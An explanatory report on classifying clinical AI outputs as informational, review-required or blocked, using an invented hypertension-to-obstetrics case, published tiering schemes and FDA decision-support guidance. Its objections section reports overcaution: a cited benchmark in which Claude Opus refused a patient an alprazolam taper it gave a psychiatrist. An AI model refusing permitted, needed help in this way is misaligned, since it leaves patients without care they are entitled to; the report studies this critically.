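# Policy gates for clinical AI: classifying recommendations and validating each new specialty before expansion

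## What a policy gate for clinical AI is

A policy gate is a rule that determines what may happen to an AI system's clinical recommendation before it reaches a clinician or a patient. A clinical recommendation is a statement about what may be wrong with a patient, what is likely to happen to them, or what somebody should do next. The gate lets some recommendations through, holds some until a clinician approves them, and blocks others. Software enforces part of the rule, and staff procedures enforce the rest. Whoever runs the gate has to decide which recommendations to let through, hold or block before the system goes live, and decide again whenever somebody proposes using the system in a new specialty or on a new group of patients.

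Recommendations vary a good deal in how much action they prompt. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which such programs count as medical devices, gives examples from most of this range. The examples near the bottom are notices of drug interactions or drug allergies. Those further up are a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, a single named antibiotic for the clinician to consider, and a draft treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which the clinician should revise and finalise.

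Software that renews prescriptions can affect patients more directly than software that issues interaction notices. A mistaken notice usually takes up some of a clinician's attention, but after a mistaken renewal the patient takes the tablets unless someone between the software and the pharmacy catches the error. Since January 2026, Utah has been running a pilot in which software from Doctronic processes renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the software from issuing new prescriptions, handling controlled substances or changing a treatment plan, and requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase.

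### Risk scores and language models

Much clinical software does one thing. For example, PREVENT, the risk calculator that American hypertension guidelines adopted in 2025, estimates only the risk of cardiovascular disease. *Updates in the 2025 AHA/ACC Hypertension Guideline* (Brown, Clark and Jones, 2026) describes a calculator that covers adults aged 30 to 79, uses facts such as kidney function and statin use, and returns the risk over 10 and 30 years. The estimate may be wrong for a given patient, but a hospital can check the calculator against what happened to its own patients.

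A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to whatever a user types. An assistant bought to help with blood pressure will also answer questions about epilepsy drugs, a child's dose or a pregnant woman's headache, whether or not anyone has tested it on such questions. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) write that the user of a broad-purpose AI tool defines its use each time, so the team that deploys it has to define the range of permitted uses and test safety and performance across that range. They also warn that these models produce false information, vary in their outputs, and sound authoritative even when the answer is uncertain. A clinician therefore can't tell from the tone of an answer that her question falls outside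 the uses the team has tested.

### Three classes, and what permission attaches to

The gate sorts outputs into three classes.

- **Informational** outputs may appear without case-by-case approval. A quotation from a guideline is a typical candidate.
- **Review-required** outputs take effect only after a qualified clinician has approved them.
- **Blocked** outputs stay inside the system, which passes the case to a clinician where the patient needs one.

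The lines between classes depend mostly on how much harm an error could do and how easily a clinician could catch it. The gate can also misroute an output by placing it in a looser or stricter class than the policy prescribes. Misrouting is a separate failure from bad advice. A sound recommendation to change a drug is still misrouted if it appears on screen as though it were reference material. Placing outputs in too strict a class fills the review queue with trivial items. It may also increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

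A health service can sensibly approve an AI model only for a particular task, specialty, population and setting, and only in a particular software version. The approval is written as an intended use, which states the patients, setting, users, inputs and decisions it covers. FDA reasons similarly when it decides which software to regulate. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, as long as a clinician weighs the result. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it stays under FDA oversight. FDA also does not intend to enforce the requirements against software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway, but it does oversee software that sorts patients with acute back pain after an injury. FDA is deciding a legal question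 and a hospital's gate a clinical one, but in both cases a change of use can change the decision even if most of the code stays the same.

The software version belongs on the list because developers keep changing their products. Health systems told Parker, Economou and Silcox, for the earlier Duke-Margolis paper *AI Governance in Health Systems*, that they and their vendors often disagreed about which updates were substantial enough to require an alert. Some products had no AI when the hospital bought them and gained it in an update. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related concern about scope creep in Utah from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford. She worries that once an institution has accepted a system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than the original got.

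### An invented case: from primary care to obstetrics

A hypothetical hospital network has licensed an assistant that runs on a language model. Its approved intended use covers only non-pregnant adults with diagnosed high blood pressure in the network's primary care clinics, and its users are physicians and nurse practitioners. The assistant reads blood pressure measurements, laboratory results and the medication list. The policy gate classifies summaries of readings and guideline look-ups as informational, and any proposal to start, stop or change a drug as review-required. It blocks everything else, including drug advice for a pregnant patient. The first year goes well, and the head of obstetrics asks to use the assistant in the antenatal clinics.

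The request is risky, even though the disease has the same name and the clinicians like the tool, because ACE inhibitors, one of the most common choices in the first field, can harm a fetus. These drugs lower blood pressure by blocking the production of a hormone that narrows blood vessels. The closely related angiotensin receptor blockers can also harm a fetus. A case report, *Use of angiotensin II receptor blocker during pregnancy*, describes both groups as the drugs of choice for hypertensive patients who are not pregnant, including many women of childbearing age. *Outpatient management of essential hypertension*, a review of clinical guidelines, links their use in pregnancy to malformations and particularly to kidney damage, and gives labetalol, methyldopa and long-acting nifedipine as the usual first choices instead.

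Blood pressure goals and urgency differ too, not just the drug list. According to Brown and colleagues, the 2025 guideline sets a goal below 130/80 for most adults and encourages them to get below 120/80, whereas the goal for chronic hypertension in pregnancy is below 140/90. For an ordinary adult in primary care with a reading of 165/112, the guideline recommends starting two drugs, preferably in a single pill. A pregnant woman with the same reading needs medication within 30 to 60 minutes if a repeat measurement within 15 minutes confirms it. An assistant that handles the first patient correctly could still dangerously delay treatment for the second.

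The category "obstetrics" is also too imprecise to determine who can receive ACE inhibitors. *Outpatient management of essential hypertension* notes that clinicians commonly use enalapril and captopril, both ACE inhibitors, in women who are breastfeeding and in the first six weeks after birth. A gate that blocked the drug class for every obstetric patient would be too strict for a woman who gave birth a week ago, and one that relied on the clinic's name would miss a woman who comes to primary care seven weeks pregnant with nothing in her record to show it. The network's rule has to depend on whether the patient is pregnant, so somebody has to make sure the software can get that information.

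### Who decides what

Four parties make decisions about a clinical AI system. The developer builds the system and decides what goes into each version and when to release it. The deployer, which is the hospital, clinic or health service that uses the system, decides where and on which patients it may run, which outputs belong in which class, and when to switch it off. The clinician decides about the individual patient and may approve, amend or refuse a review-required output. The regulator decides what the law allows the other three to do.

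Joyce and colleagues describe US federal oversight as split between FDA, the health department's civil rights office and the office that oversees health information technology, with states adding laws of their own. In Utah, state officials waived the legal requirements that would have stopped an AI program from handling prescriptions, and FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible and that the state also agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. Then 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern. TechTarget reports that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made and wanted the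 pilot suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in April with its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

In Utah, one company, Doctronic, built the software, offers the service, and employs the physicians whose reviews supplied the first results. In a hospital, the developer and the reviewing clinicians normally work for different organisations, so the network in the invented case already has a check that Utah had to add later by starting an independent review.

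### Five measures

Suppose the network tests whether its assistant flags prescriptions that are unsafe in pregnancy. In this invented example, the test uses 1,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are unsafe. The assistant flags 90 of the unsafe prescriptions and 45 of the 900 safe ones.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real problems that the system catches, here 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of problem-free cases that the system correctly leaves alone, here 855 of 900, or 95%.
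- **Positive predictive value** is the share of the system's flags that turn out to be right, here 90 of 135, or 67%, and it falls when the problem becomes rarer even if the other two figures hold.
- **Calibration** is the match between predicted and actual frequencies, so that among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in 100 go on to have the event.
- **Agreement rate** is the share of AI decisions that a reviewing clinician judges appropriate.

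Unlike the first four, the agreement rate requires only a reviewer, not independent knowledge of the truth, so it is easy to collect and easy to read too much into. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, TechTarget reports, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28% to a physician, who considered the escalation appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the rest. Pooling the two groups gives about 85% agreement, so the headline figure can change by several points depending on which decisions it includes. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

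The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This is mildly reassuring, though it limits how high the agreement rate can be expected to go. If two physicians reading the same file agree nine times in ten, an AI can hardly be expected to do much better. The rate also doesn't show when the physician and the software made the same mistake.

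### How health systems decide now

Most health systems already have some way of reviewing AI tools. Parker and colleagues define AI governance as the practice of reviewing and evaluating individual AI tools so that a health system can use them safely, fairly and legally with its own patients. In the systems they studied, the final decision belonged to whoever paid for the tool, to the review group, or to senior executives who relied on the group's advice. Some review groups could veto a tool, while others could only make recommendations. The groups often included members from clinical care, IT, law, privacy and ethics, but some had only one to three people, and their assessments sometimes relied on performance figures the developer supplied.

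Joyce and colleagues recommend dividing the work between two teams. The deployment team, which includes someone who knows the clinical workflow and someone who knows the technology, defines the range of use, supplies test results from the health system's own patients where possible, and writes the plan for monitoring the tool and for working without it. A separate governance team, with no shared members if possible, then reviews the case. Joyce and colleagues also recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, listing its purpose, users, conditions of use and the person responsible for it. Bryan Health, one of their examples, has five specialist groups, each with a 12-question assessment, and a central workgroup that decides which proposals need all five.

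For the network in the invented case, the weakness of such arrangements is that the committee decides on each tool as a whole. Having already approved the assistant, it could easily treat the obstetrics request as a matter of adding user accounts. Joyce and colleagues say that changes to a tool or its risk plan may require a fresh review, but someone has to recognise that a new group of patients is such a change.

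Published frameworks offer limited practical help. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, screened about 9,200 records, searched websites and reference lists, and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems. All 19 stress multidisciplinary bodies, 18 include validation or evaluation, 17 risk assessment and 16 monitoring, but only nine cover how a tool fits into clinical work. Seventeen scored 3 or less out of 7 on implementability, which covered feasibility, resources and likely barriers. The frameworks also assigned responsibilities so differently that the reviewers abandoned a full synthesis of who should do what. A committee that followed most of them would know to validate the assistant before extending it to obstetrics, but would still have to work out how to validate it and who could block the expansion.

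## Sorting recommendations into three classes

The hospital network's first policy describes each class in only one line. Clinicians managed with it for the first year, but some outputs fit none of the descriptions well. For example, a statement that a patient needs no change in treatment isn't the kind of drug proposal that needs review, but if it's wrong, high blood pressure could go untreated for months. Read strictly, the policy blocks this statement because it blocks everything it doesn't mention, but a hurried programmer might well classify it as a summary. The committee needs a fuller policy before it can sensibly discuss obstetrics.

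### Writing the policy

The committee starts by listing the kinds of output the assistant can produce. The developer's description helps, but a few hundred real questions and answers from the first year will show more, because clinicians ask for things nobody planned. Clinicians then score each kind of output on six criteria:

- how severe and how reversible the harm from a mistake would be
- how much time there is to correct it
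- how specific the output is to one patient
- whether a clinician or a patient will read it
- whether a reviewer can check its basis
- how strong the evidence is in that specialty

The scores determine the class. Each line of the policy then gets a named owner, and the last line covers anything the other lines don't.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) offers a good model for the scoring. It used 100 real consultations between generalists and specialists to compile 4,249 actions a physician might take, such as ordering a urine culture or starting an antibiotic. Several specialists rated each action on a scale that combined how far the benefit outweighs the harm with how severe the harm would be under the World Health Organization's definitions. The scale covered both taking a wrong action and leaving out a right one. For actions that were appropriate or inappropriate,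 the specialists' ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. A hospital can't rate thousands of actions, but three clinicians could probably rate 50 kinds of output in a few afternoons.

Averaging the six scores would be a mistake, because an output that is easy to check and well supported by evidence can still kill someone if nobody has time to check it. It is safer to ask a few questions in a fixed order and stop at the first that applies:

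1. Block the output if it falls outside the intended use, or if nobody has evidence that the system handles it acceptably in that specialty.
2. Block it if a mistake could do serious harm before a reviewer could catch it.
3. Show it as informational if it proposes nothing for a particular patient, its reader is a clinician who can check the source in a moment, and a mistake would do little harm.
4. Require review for everything else on the list.

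The owner of a line in the policy decides when it changes and is accountable if it is wrong. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Akgün and Akgün, 2026) lists six functions that need an owner before a hospital switches a system on, including the classification of outputs. Akgün and Akgün hold the hospital, not the developer, accountable for that classification. They use the term "epistemic placebo" for oversight that looks good on paper but lacks, for example, a competent named reviewer or a record of the reviewer's decisions. A policy that assigns every line to "the AI committee" comes close to that. For clinics too small to find an owner for each function, they recommend using language models only for drafts and reminders.

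### The six criteria

The scorer should consider severity and reversibility together, because a serious error that can be quickly undone may be less dangerous than a moderate one that is permanent. Akgün and Akgün compare a misdirected referral letter, which is easy to fix, with an inappropriate treatment recommendation, which may not be. The scorer should also consider both outputs that are wrong and outputs that are right but incomplete. In Wu and colleagues' tests of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, more than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions, so a committee that considers only false statements will miss most of the danger.

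Time matters because even a reversible error can cause harm before anyone corrects it. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (2026), by Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, excludes drug dosing, ventilator settings and triage from routine use in intensive care for roughly this reason. In the network's primary care clinics, a pharmacist or nurse usually has hours or days to query a new prescription. Time also counts against slow review, since a two-hour queue could harm the pregnant woman with a blood pressure reading of 165/112 even if the reviewer were excellent. When time is that short, the usual answer is to call a person instead of using the AI.

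Readers will use an output differently depending on how specific it is to one patient. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, contrast "What is MRI?", which calls for an explanation, with "Given the summary, is MRI appropriate?", which calls for a judgement about a patient. They accept that a general explanation may leave out a contraindication that applies to one person, so they want it to avoid language that sounds like advice. An omission that is harmless in a textbook can be dangerous when the same text appears beside a patient's name.

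The reader matters partly because a clinician can catch errors that a patient can't, and partly because a language model may answer the two differently. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) pairs questions about matching cases, one worded as a patient would ask it and one as a doctor would. In one pair, the patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam, a sedative, for three years, has ten days of tablets left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule in all five graded answers, but gave the psychiatrist one in all five. Across the five models Gringras could compare, an AI judge, whose scores he checked against physicians', rated answers to patients 0.22 points worse for leaving out important information, on a scale of 0 to 4. The gap is modest, and the paired questions also differed in wording and clinical detail, but it is enough to show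 that a hospital can't test an assistant with doctors' questions and assume patients will get the same answers. Patients may also do less with a good answer. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people using language models did no better than the control group, although the models alone identified the condition 94.9% of the time.

Whether a reviewer can check the basis for a recommendation depends partly on what appears on the screen. The reviewer needs the source passage itself, or the laboratory value with its date, and not just the name of the source. Ye and colleagues report that models often cite papers that are only loosely relevant or don't fully support the claim. The source itself can also be wrong. Akgün and Akgün cite a test of 20 language models that accepted false medical claims 31.7% of the time, and 46.1% of the time when the claims were written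 in the style of hospital discharge notes. If a model accurately summarizes a mistaken note, the reviewer will catch the error only by knowing the patient or looking at the original data.

The last criterion, strength of evidence, can put the same kind of output in different classes in different departments. A single hospital policy for "treatment suggestions" would not account for these differences. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a systematic review of AI in the meetings where cancer specialists agree on treatment, supports near-term use for case summaries and guideline retrieval but considers guideline-driven treatment recommendations riskier. *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* found no clinical validation of a language model for disorders of the cornea's inner layer, and concludes that such tools belong in documentation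 and research there, not in diagnosis or choice of treatment. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* found answers that were largely accurate but variable and sometimes unsafe, and advises against clinical use for now.

### How published schemes compare

Several groups have published tiers for medical language models, mostly in 2026. Mohammad, Jimenez-Solem and colleagues (2026) propose four tiers of risk in *Self-regulating the use of large language models in clinical practice*, a comment in BMJ Health & Care Informatics. Patient education and administration are low risk, summaries of records and guidelines are moderate, and personalised treatment recommendations are high. The critical tier covers autonomous diagnosis and prescribing, which they would keep out of routine care without regulatory approval, safety trials and a human able to override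 the system. Akgün and Akgün's ETR (epistemic authority, trust and responsibility) framework also has four tiers, but it sorts outputs by the kind of claim they make. Drafts are Tier 1, reminders Tier 2, suggestions Tier 3 and statements of evidence Tier 4.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for language models that judge the work of other language models. Its tiers run from research use (A) through support work that a human verifies (B) to direct influence on patient care (C), and the tier determines how thoroughly the hospital must validate the judge. The network could use MedJUDGE if it ever wants a second model to check its assistant, but unlike the other two schemes, MedJUDGE doesn't classify the assistant's recommendations.

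Autonomy schemes classify a system by what it may do. Ye and colleagues use four levels. At L0 the system explains, at L1 it extracts and organises information, at L2 it makes recommendations about a patient, and at L3 it prepares actions such as a draft order and waits for a clinician to sign.

| Scheme | Levels | What receives a level | Main basis | A drug interaction warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
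| Mohammad and colleagues | Low, moderate, high, critical | Application | Potential harm | Moderate |
| Akgün and Akgün (ETR) | Tiers 1–4 | Deployment, with escalation if an output exceeds its tier | Kind of claim and the checking it needs | Tier 4, the highest |
| Li and colleagues (MedJUDGE) | Tiers A–C | Deployment of a model that judges other outputs | Influence on patient care | Tier C, if the judge's verdict informs prescribing |
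| Devanand and colleagues | Tiers 1–3 | Task in intensive care | Harm, reversibility, judgement needed | Not listed; drug dosing is Tier 3 |
| Ye and colleagues | L0–L3 | The system's permitted role | Autonomy | L2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Rating for each action | Individual recommendation | Benefit against harm, and severity | Depends on the case |

The last column shows how little the schemes agree. Mohammad and colleagues put an interaction warning in the second-lowest tier because a clinician still decides what to do about it. Akgün and Akgün put a statement that two drugs must not be combined in the top tier because the reader may accept it as established fact. Devanand and colleagues count drafting discharge summaries as low risk, while Mohammad and colleagues count writing them as high risk. Patient education is low risk for Mohammad and colleagues but L2 for Ye and colleagues, who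 have tailored explanations in mind. Some of these differences arise because each group imagined different uses, but a hospital that adopted a scheme by name would also adopt its authors' guesses about those uses.

The tiers are informed guesses, and the criteria behind them are more useful. Akgün and Akgün describe their tiers as proposals that need testing before adoption. Six authors settled the intensive care tiers by discussion and call them a source of hypotheses rather than a guideline ready for practice. Nobody has yet shown that hospitals using any of these schemes harm fewer patients.

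### What a tier for the whole application misses

Most of these schemes classify an application, a task or a deployment, with two exceptions. Wu and colleagues rate individual recommendations, but to test models rather than to run a gate. MisRAM, described in BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor dietitian or therapist* (2025), scores outputs for incompleteness, deceptiveness, inaccuracy and potential harm to health. Under ETR, the hospital assigns a tier to the deployment in advance, although the scheme is described as classifying outputs.

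A tool meant for drafting may begin to suggest diagnoses halfway through a conversation. Akgün and Akgün address this with escalation triggers. A higher tier's requirements apply to the whole interaction if the system produces content typical of that tier, a clinician asks a question that calls for such content, or the system starts behaving differently from its validated use. In their example, a diagnostic assistant issues a drug interaction alert, and a junior clinician accepts it without checking. Under ETR, the alert should have triggered review by a senior clinician before anyone changed the medication.

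The triggers help, but they need something that can recognise a higher-tier output when it appears, which means the hospital is already classifying individual outputs. Applying the highest tier to the whole interaction also sends more to review than necessary. In the network's clinics, one proposal to change a dose would send the guideline quotation and the list of readings to the reviewer too. If the network instead gave the whole assistant the tier that suits its usual work, the occasional dangerous output would get through unreviewed. A record kept for each application also shows only that the assistant failed, not that it failed on kidney function in patients taking two drugs.

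The network needs both an intended use for the assistant and a class for each kind of output within that use. Devanand and colleagues point out that identical outputs may be appropriate in one setting and unacceptable in another. For example, "start an ACE inhibitor" may be appropriate in primary care but unacceptable in an antenatal clinic.

### Eleven outputs from the blood pressure assistant

The network might fill in the first part of its policy as follows. The classifications are examples, and another hospital could reasonably put a few of the recommendations in different classes. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor.

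| Output | Class | What decides it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guideline's advice to start two drugs at very high readings, quoted with a link to the passage | Informational | General, and easy to check | Hypertension lead |
| A dated list of the patient's last six readings, copied from the record | Informational | About one patient, but proposes nothing | Hypertension lead |
| A notice from the pharmacy's database that two drugs on the patient's list interact | Informational | A delayed warning is useless, and a false one costs a little attention | Chief pharmacist |
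| The two-drug advice, followed by "this patient takes only lisinopril" | Review-required | Now amounts to a proposal to add a drug | Hypertension lead |
| A proposal to raise the lisinopril dose | Review-required | Could do serious harm, but a reviewer can check it against the laboratory results in time | Hypertension lead |
| "No change in treatment needed" | Review-required | May stop anyone from looking further | Hypertension lead |
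| A draft letter explaining results to a patient | Review-required | The patient can't check it | Nursing lead |
| A 10-year risk figure that the language model produced without using the risk calculator | Blocked | No reviewer can see where it came from | Hypertension lead |
| Sound drug advice for a patient with a reading of 190/125 and chest pain, with no mention of urgent referral | Blocked, with an immediate alert | The omission could be fatal within hours | Emergency lead |
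| Any drug advice for a pregnant patient | Blocked, and the case goes to the obstetric team | No local evidence, and possible harm to the fetus | Obstetric lead |
| A dose for an epilepsy drug | Blocked | Not on the list | Governance chair |

The quotation about two drugs changes class when the assistant adds that this patient takes only lisinopril, even though the quotation's wording stays the same. On its own, it could be shown to any clinician for any patient. With the addition, the clinician will correctly read the two sentences as "add a second drug". A workable test is to ask whether the text would still make sense in a different patient's record. The bare quotation passes this test, while the list of readings fails it but is still informational because it proposes nothing. The test therefore needs a second question about what a reader who believed the text would do next.

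Interaction notices are harder to classify. Akgün and Akgün would want formal verification, and a wrong notice could lead a clinician to stop a drug the patient needs. The network treats the notices as informational only because they come from a database that pharmacists maintain, and because holding a warning for approval defeats its purpose. If the language model generated the notices without the database, they would belong in the review-required class at best. Any recommendation about which of the two drugs to stop needs review in either case.

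The patient with chest pain is the hardest case in the table, because everything the assistant wrote is correct but the patient needs an emergency assessment. Suppose the clinician enters the reading and the symptom and asks which drug to add, and the assistant names a suitable drug and dose. A gate that checks only this answer will class it as an ordinary drug proposal and send it for review. The reviewer, who has been asked about a drug, may well check the drug and approve it. The rule therefore has to depend on the clinician's input as well as the assistant's output. If the reading is above a threshold set by the emergency lead, or the question includes certain symptoms, the gate withholds the routine answer and shows a fixed message that clinicians wrote in advance. This message needs no case-by-case approval because it isn't an AI recommendation.

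### Outputs that are not on the list

No list of recommendations will be complete, because a system that will answer almost anything has no finite set of outputs for a hospital to score. Developers face a similar problem under European device rules, which expect them to state a clear intended use, then identify the risks, reduce them and monitor what remains. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine*, argue that this sequence conflicts with the requirement to state an intended use when the device is a medical language model.

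The network blocks unlisted outputs by default instead of sending them for review. Review would discard fewer outputs, but the reviewers were chosen for their knowledge of blood pressure. A hypertension nurse practitioner who receives a dose for an epilepsy drug can only approve something she isn't qualified to judge or look the answer up from scratch, in which case the assistant has saved no time. Sending unlisted outputs for review would also remove the pressure to extend the list, because everything would appear to be working.

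A default block is tolerable only if it is visible. The clinician should see that the question falls outside the approved use and where to take it instead, such as the drug reference or the on-call pharmacist. The gate should also log each blocked output so that the governance chair can see which ones recur. If clinicians ask about kidney disease 40 times a month, that is a reason to score and test those outputs, and perhaps to add a line to the policy, but it isn't evidence that the answers are safe.

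### Objections

One objection is that rephrasing a question can change the assistant's recommendation and so move it to a different class. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice, found that even strong models changed their recommendations when the patient's text varied in clinically irrelevant ways. Wu and colleagues rewrote each of their 100 cases in ten ways that left the right answer unchanged, and every model did worse on the rewritten versions. The effect can be small for simple tasks. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), about 2% of pairs of questions with the same meaning (38 of 1,664) got one right answer and one wrong one. But those questions asked for facts already in the record, and advice leaves more room to vary. The practical response is to put several phrasings of each question through the gate before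 trusting a line of the policy.

In the second version, only the recommendation's grammar changes. "Add amlodipine" is a proposal, and "Many patients in this situation benefit from amlodipine" is the same proposal written as a fact. Akgün and Akgün's content triggers include phrases such as "Based on clinical evidence", and a gate that relied on such phrases would miss the second wording. The policy should define each class by what a reader who believed the output would do, and its examples should include disguised proposals. Two careful people will still sometimes disagree about whether a sentence proposes anything, and when they do, the stricter class should apply.

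Another fair objection is that informational text still steers decisions. If the assistant shows the guideline's encouragement to get below 120/80 next to a reading of 128/78, the clinician is more likely to prescribe, even though the text is accurate and proposes nothing. General teaching material can also do direct harm. Devanand and colleagues describe a trainee who learns an inaccurate resuscitation procedure from a language model and uses it in an emergency, and they move education for bedside use up a tier because of this risk. There is experimental evidence that AI text changes what physicians decide. In Wu and colleagues' randomised study of 101 physicians, those with AI assistance wrote better management plans than those without. However, the assisted physicians left out many of the assistant's valuable suggestions, and the text they saw was open advice rather than reference material.

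Medically minded committees have good reason to find this objection convincing, partly because the name "informational" suggests that nothing follows from the text. These outputs may influence a decision, but a mistake in one would do little harm and the clinician could find it quickly. That is a reason to keep the class small, to sample its outputs regularly, and to check which information the assistant selected as well as whether it was accurate.

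Blocking recommendations can also harm patients, which is the objection cautious committees are most likely to underrate. Wu and colleagues included a hypothetical comparator that did nothing in every case. It had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the AI systems. On those figures, a gate that blocked everything and put nothing in its place would have been more dangerous than the worst system in the comparison. The figures overstate the harm blocking would do in a hospital, because a physician had already judged that every patient in these cases needed a specialist's advice, and because a real block passes the patient to somebody. The harm depends mostly on how long that handover takes.

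Gringras's alprazolam case shows what can happen when it takes too long. The patient had already tried the standard routes and said so. When the model refused, it warned against stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, but withdrawal from that dose can cause seizures, and the patient had ten days of tablets. The answer to the psychiatrist wasn't simply better, because ten days is too short for a safe taper and the benchmark's own reference answer treats such a schedule as an emergency bridge. Gringras built his scenarios to set caution against need, so they can't show how often this happens in practice. The harm is also difficult to measure. A second AI evaluator found no harm in 87% of the answers that the first had judged harmful for leaving something out.

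The network can deal with much of this by scoring the risk of blocking a recommendation as well as the risk of giving it. For each blocked line, the owner writes down what happens to the patient if the assistant stays silent, who takes over and how soon. For the epilepsy question, the clinician opens a drug reference and loses a few minutes. For a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 165/112, the line has to name a person who can see her and start treatment within the hour, including at night and on weekends. If the obstetric lead can't promise that, the clinic has a dangerous gap in its care whether or not it uses AI, and blocking the assistant's advice won't close it.

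## Legal limits on what each class may contain

Laws and regulations already determine parts of the network's policy, so it can't set every rule by weighing harms. In the United States, federal device law determines which outputs a developer may offer without FDA oversight, and some states forbid particular outputs. European law places duties on the hospital as well as the developer. The network may set stricter rules than the law requires, but the committee needs to know which legal limits it can't relax.

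### When decision support is not a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical software out of the legal definition of a medical device. In its guidance of January 2026, FDA explains the four criteria that the software must meet:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements from equipment such as heart monitors.
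2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any one of these is a device. The test applies to each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device functions. This suits the network, which already classifies its assistant's outputs by kind.

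Whether software meets the criterion on inputs can depend on how frequent the measurements are. FDA treats a blood pressure reading from a clinic visit as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. The network's assistant reads clinic measurements, so it probably meets the criterion. If the developer connected it to a wearable cuff that takes readings all day, the assistant could become a device without any change to its advice.

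A developer can sell a function that counts as a device if it meets FDA's requirements, which for many devices include clearance or approval before sale. For language models, though, these requirements are currently close to a ban in practice. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The network should therefore ask the developer which of the assistant's functions it considers devices, and get the reasons in writing.

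### Software that makes a single recommendation

In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), this seemed to require developers to list several options even when only one was appropriate. FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of its examples is software that usually offers several possible diagnoses but may offer one when the alternatives are highly improbable.

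Lawyers disagree about the legal effect. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) tells developers that software with a single recommendation can now count as non-device software. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) argues that such software still fails the criterion on recommendations and that FDA is choosing not to regulate it. FDA's wording supports Gonzalez and Newberger, because FDA still says that software giving a specific output or directive fails that criterion, and then offers enforcement discretion, a decision not to enforce rules that apply.

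The hospital network should record, for each line of its policy, whether the output falls outside the device definition or depends on FDA's current enforcement policy, because FDA can withdraw that policy without any change in the statute. The network should also record who decided that only one option was appropriate, since Covington points out that FDA hasn't explained how developers should judge this.

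### Automation and time-critical decisions

Under the criterion on recommendations, the 2022 guidance also discussed how automated the software was and how quickly the clinician had to act. FDA removed that discussion from the criterion in the 2026 version, and law firms disagree about what this changed. Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) reports that FDA removed its discussion of automation bias and no longer automatically excludes software for time-critical decisions. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) concludes that FDA has widened the range of software that can avoid device status. Covington, Cooley, and Gonzalez and Newberger say FDA moved these considerations to the criterion on independent review.

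They are right. In its discussion of independent review, FDA says that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the recommendation. FDA also explains automation bias there and says it considers the level of automation. FDA reissued the guidance on January 29, after Arnold & Porter and Sheppard Mullin had published, but this doesn't explain the two firms' reading, because Gonzalez and Newberger had already quoted the relevant passage on January 8. Software has to meet all four criteria, so time-critical software remains under FDA oversight even though the ground for excluding it has moved from one criterion to another.

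FDA still doesn't define "time-critical". Cooley's summary mentions a response within 24 hours, but that figure comes from FDA's cardiovascular example and isn't a general limit. The category also extends beyond emergencies to software that uses measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital admission.

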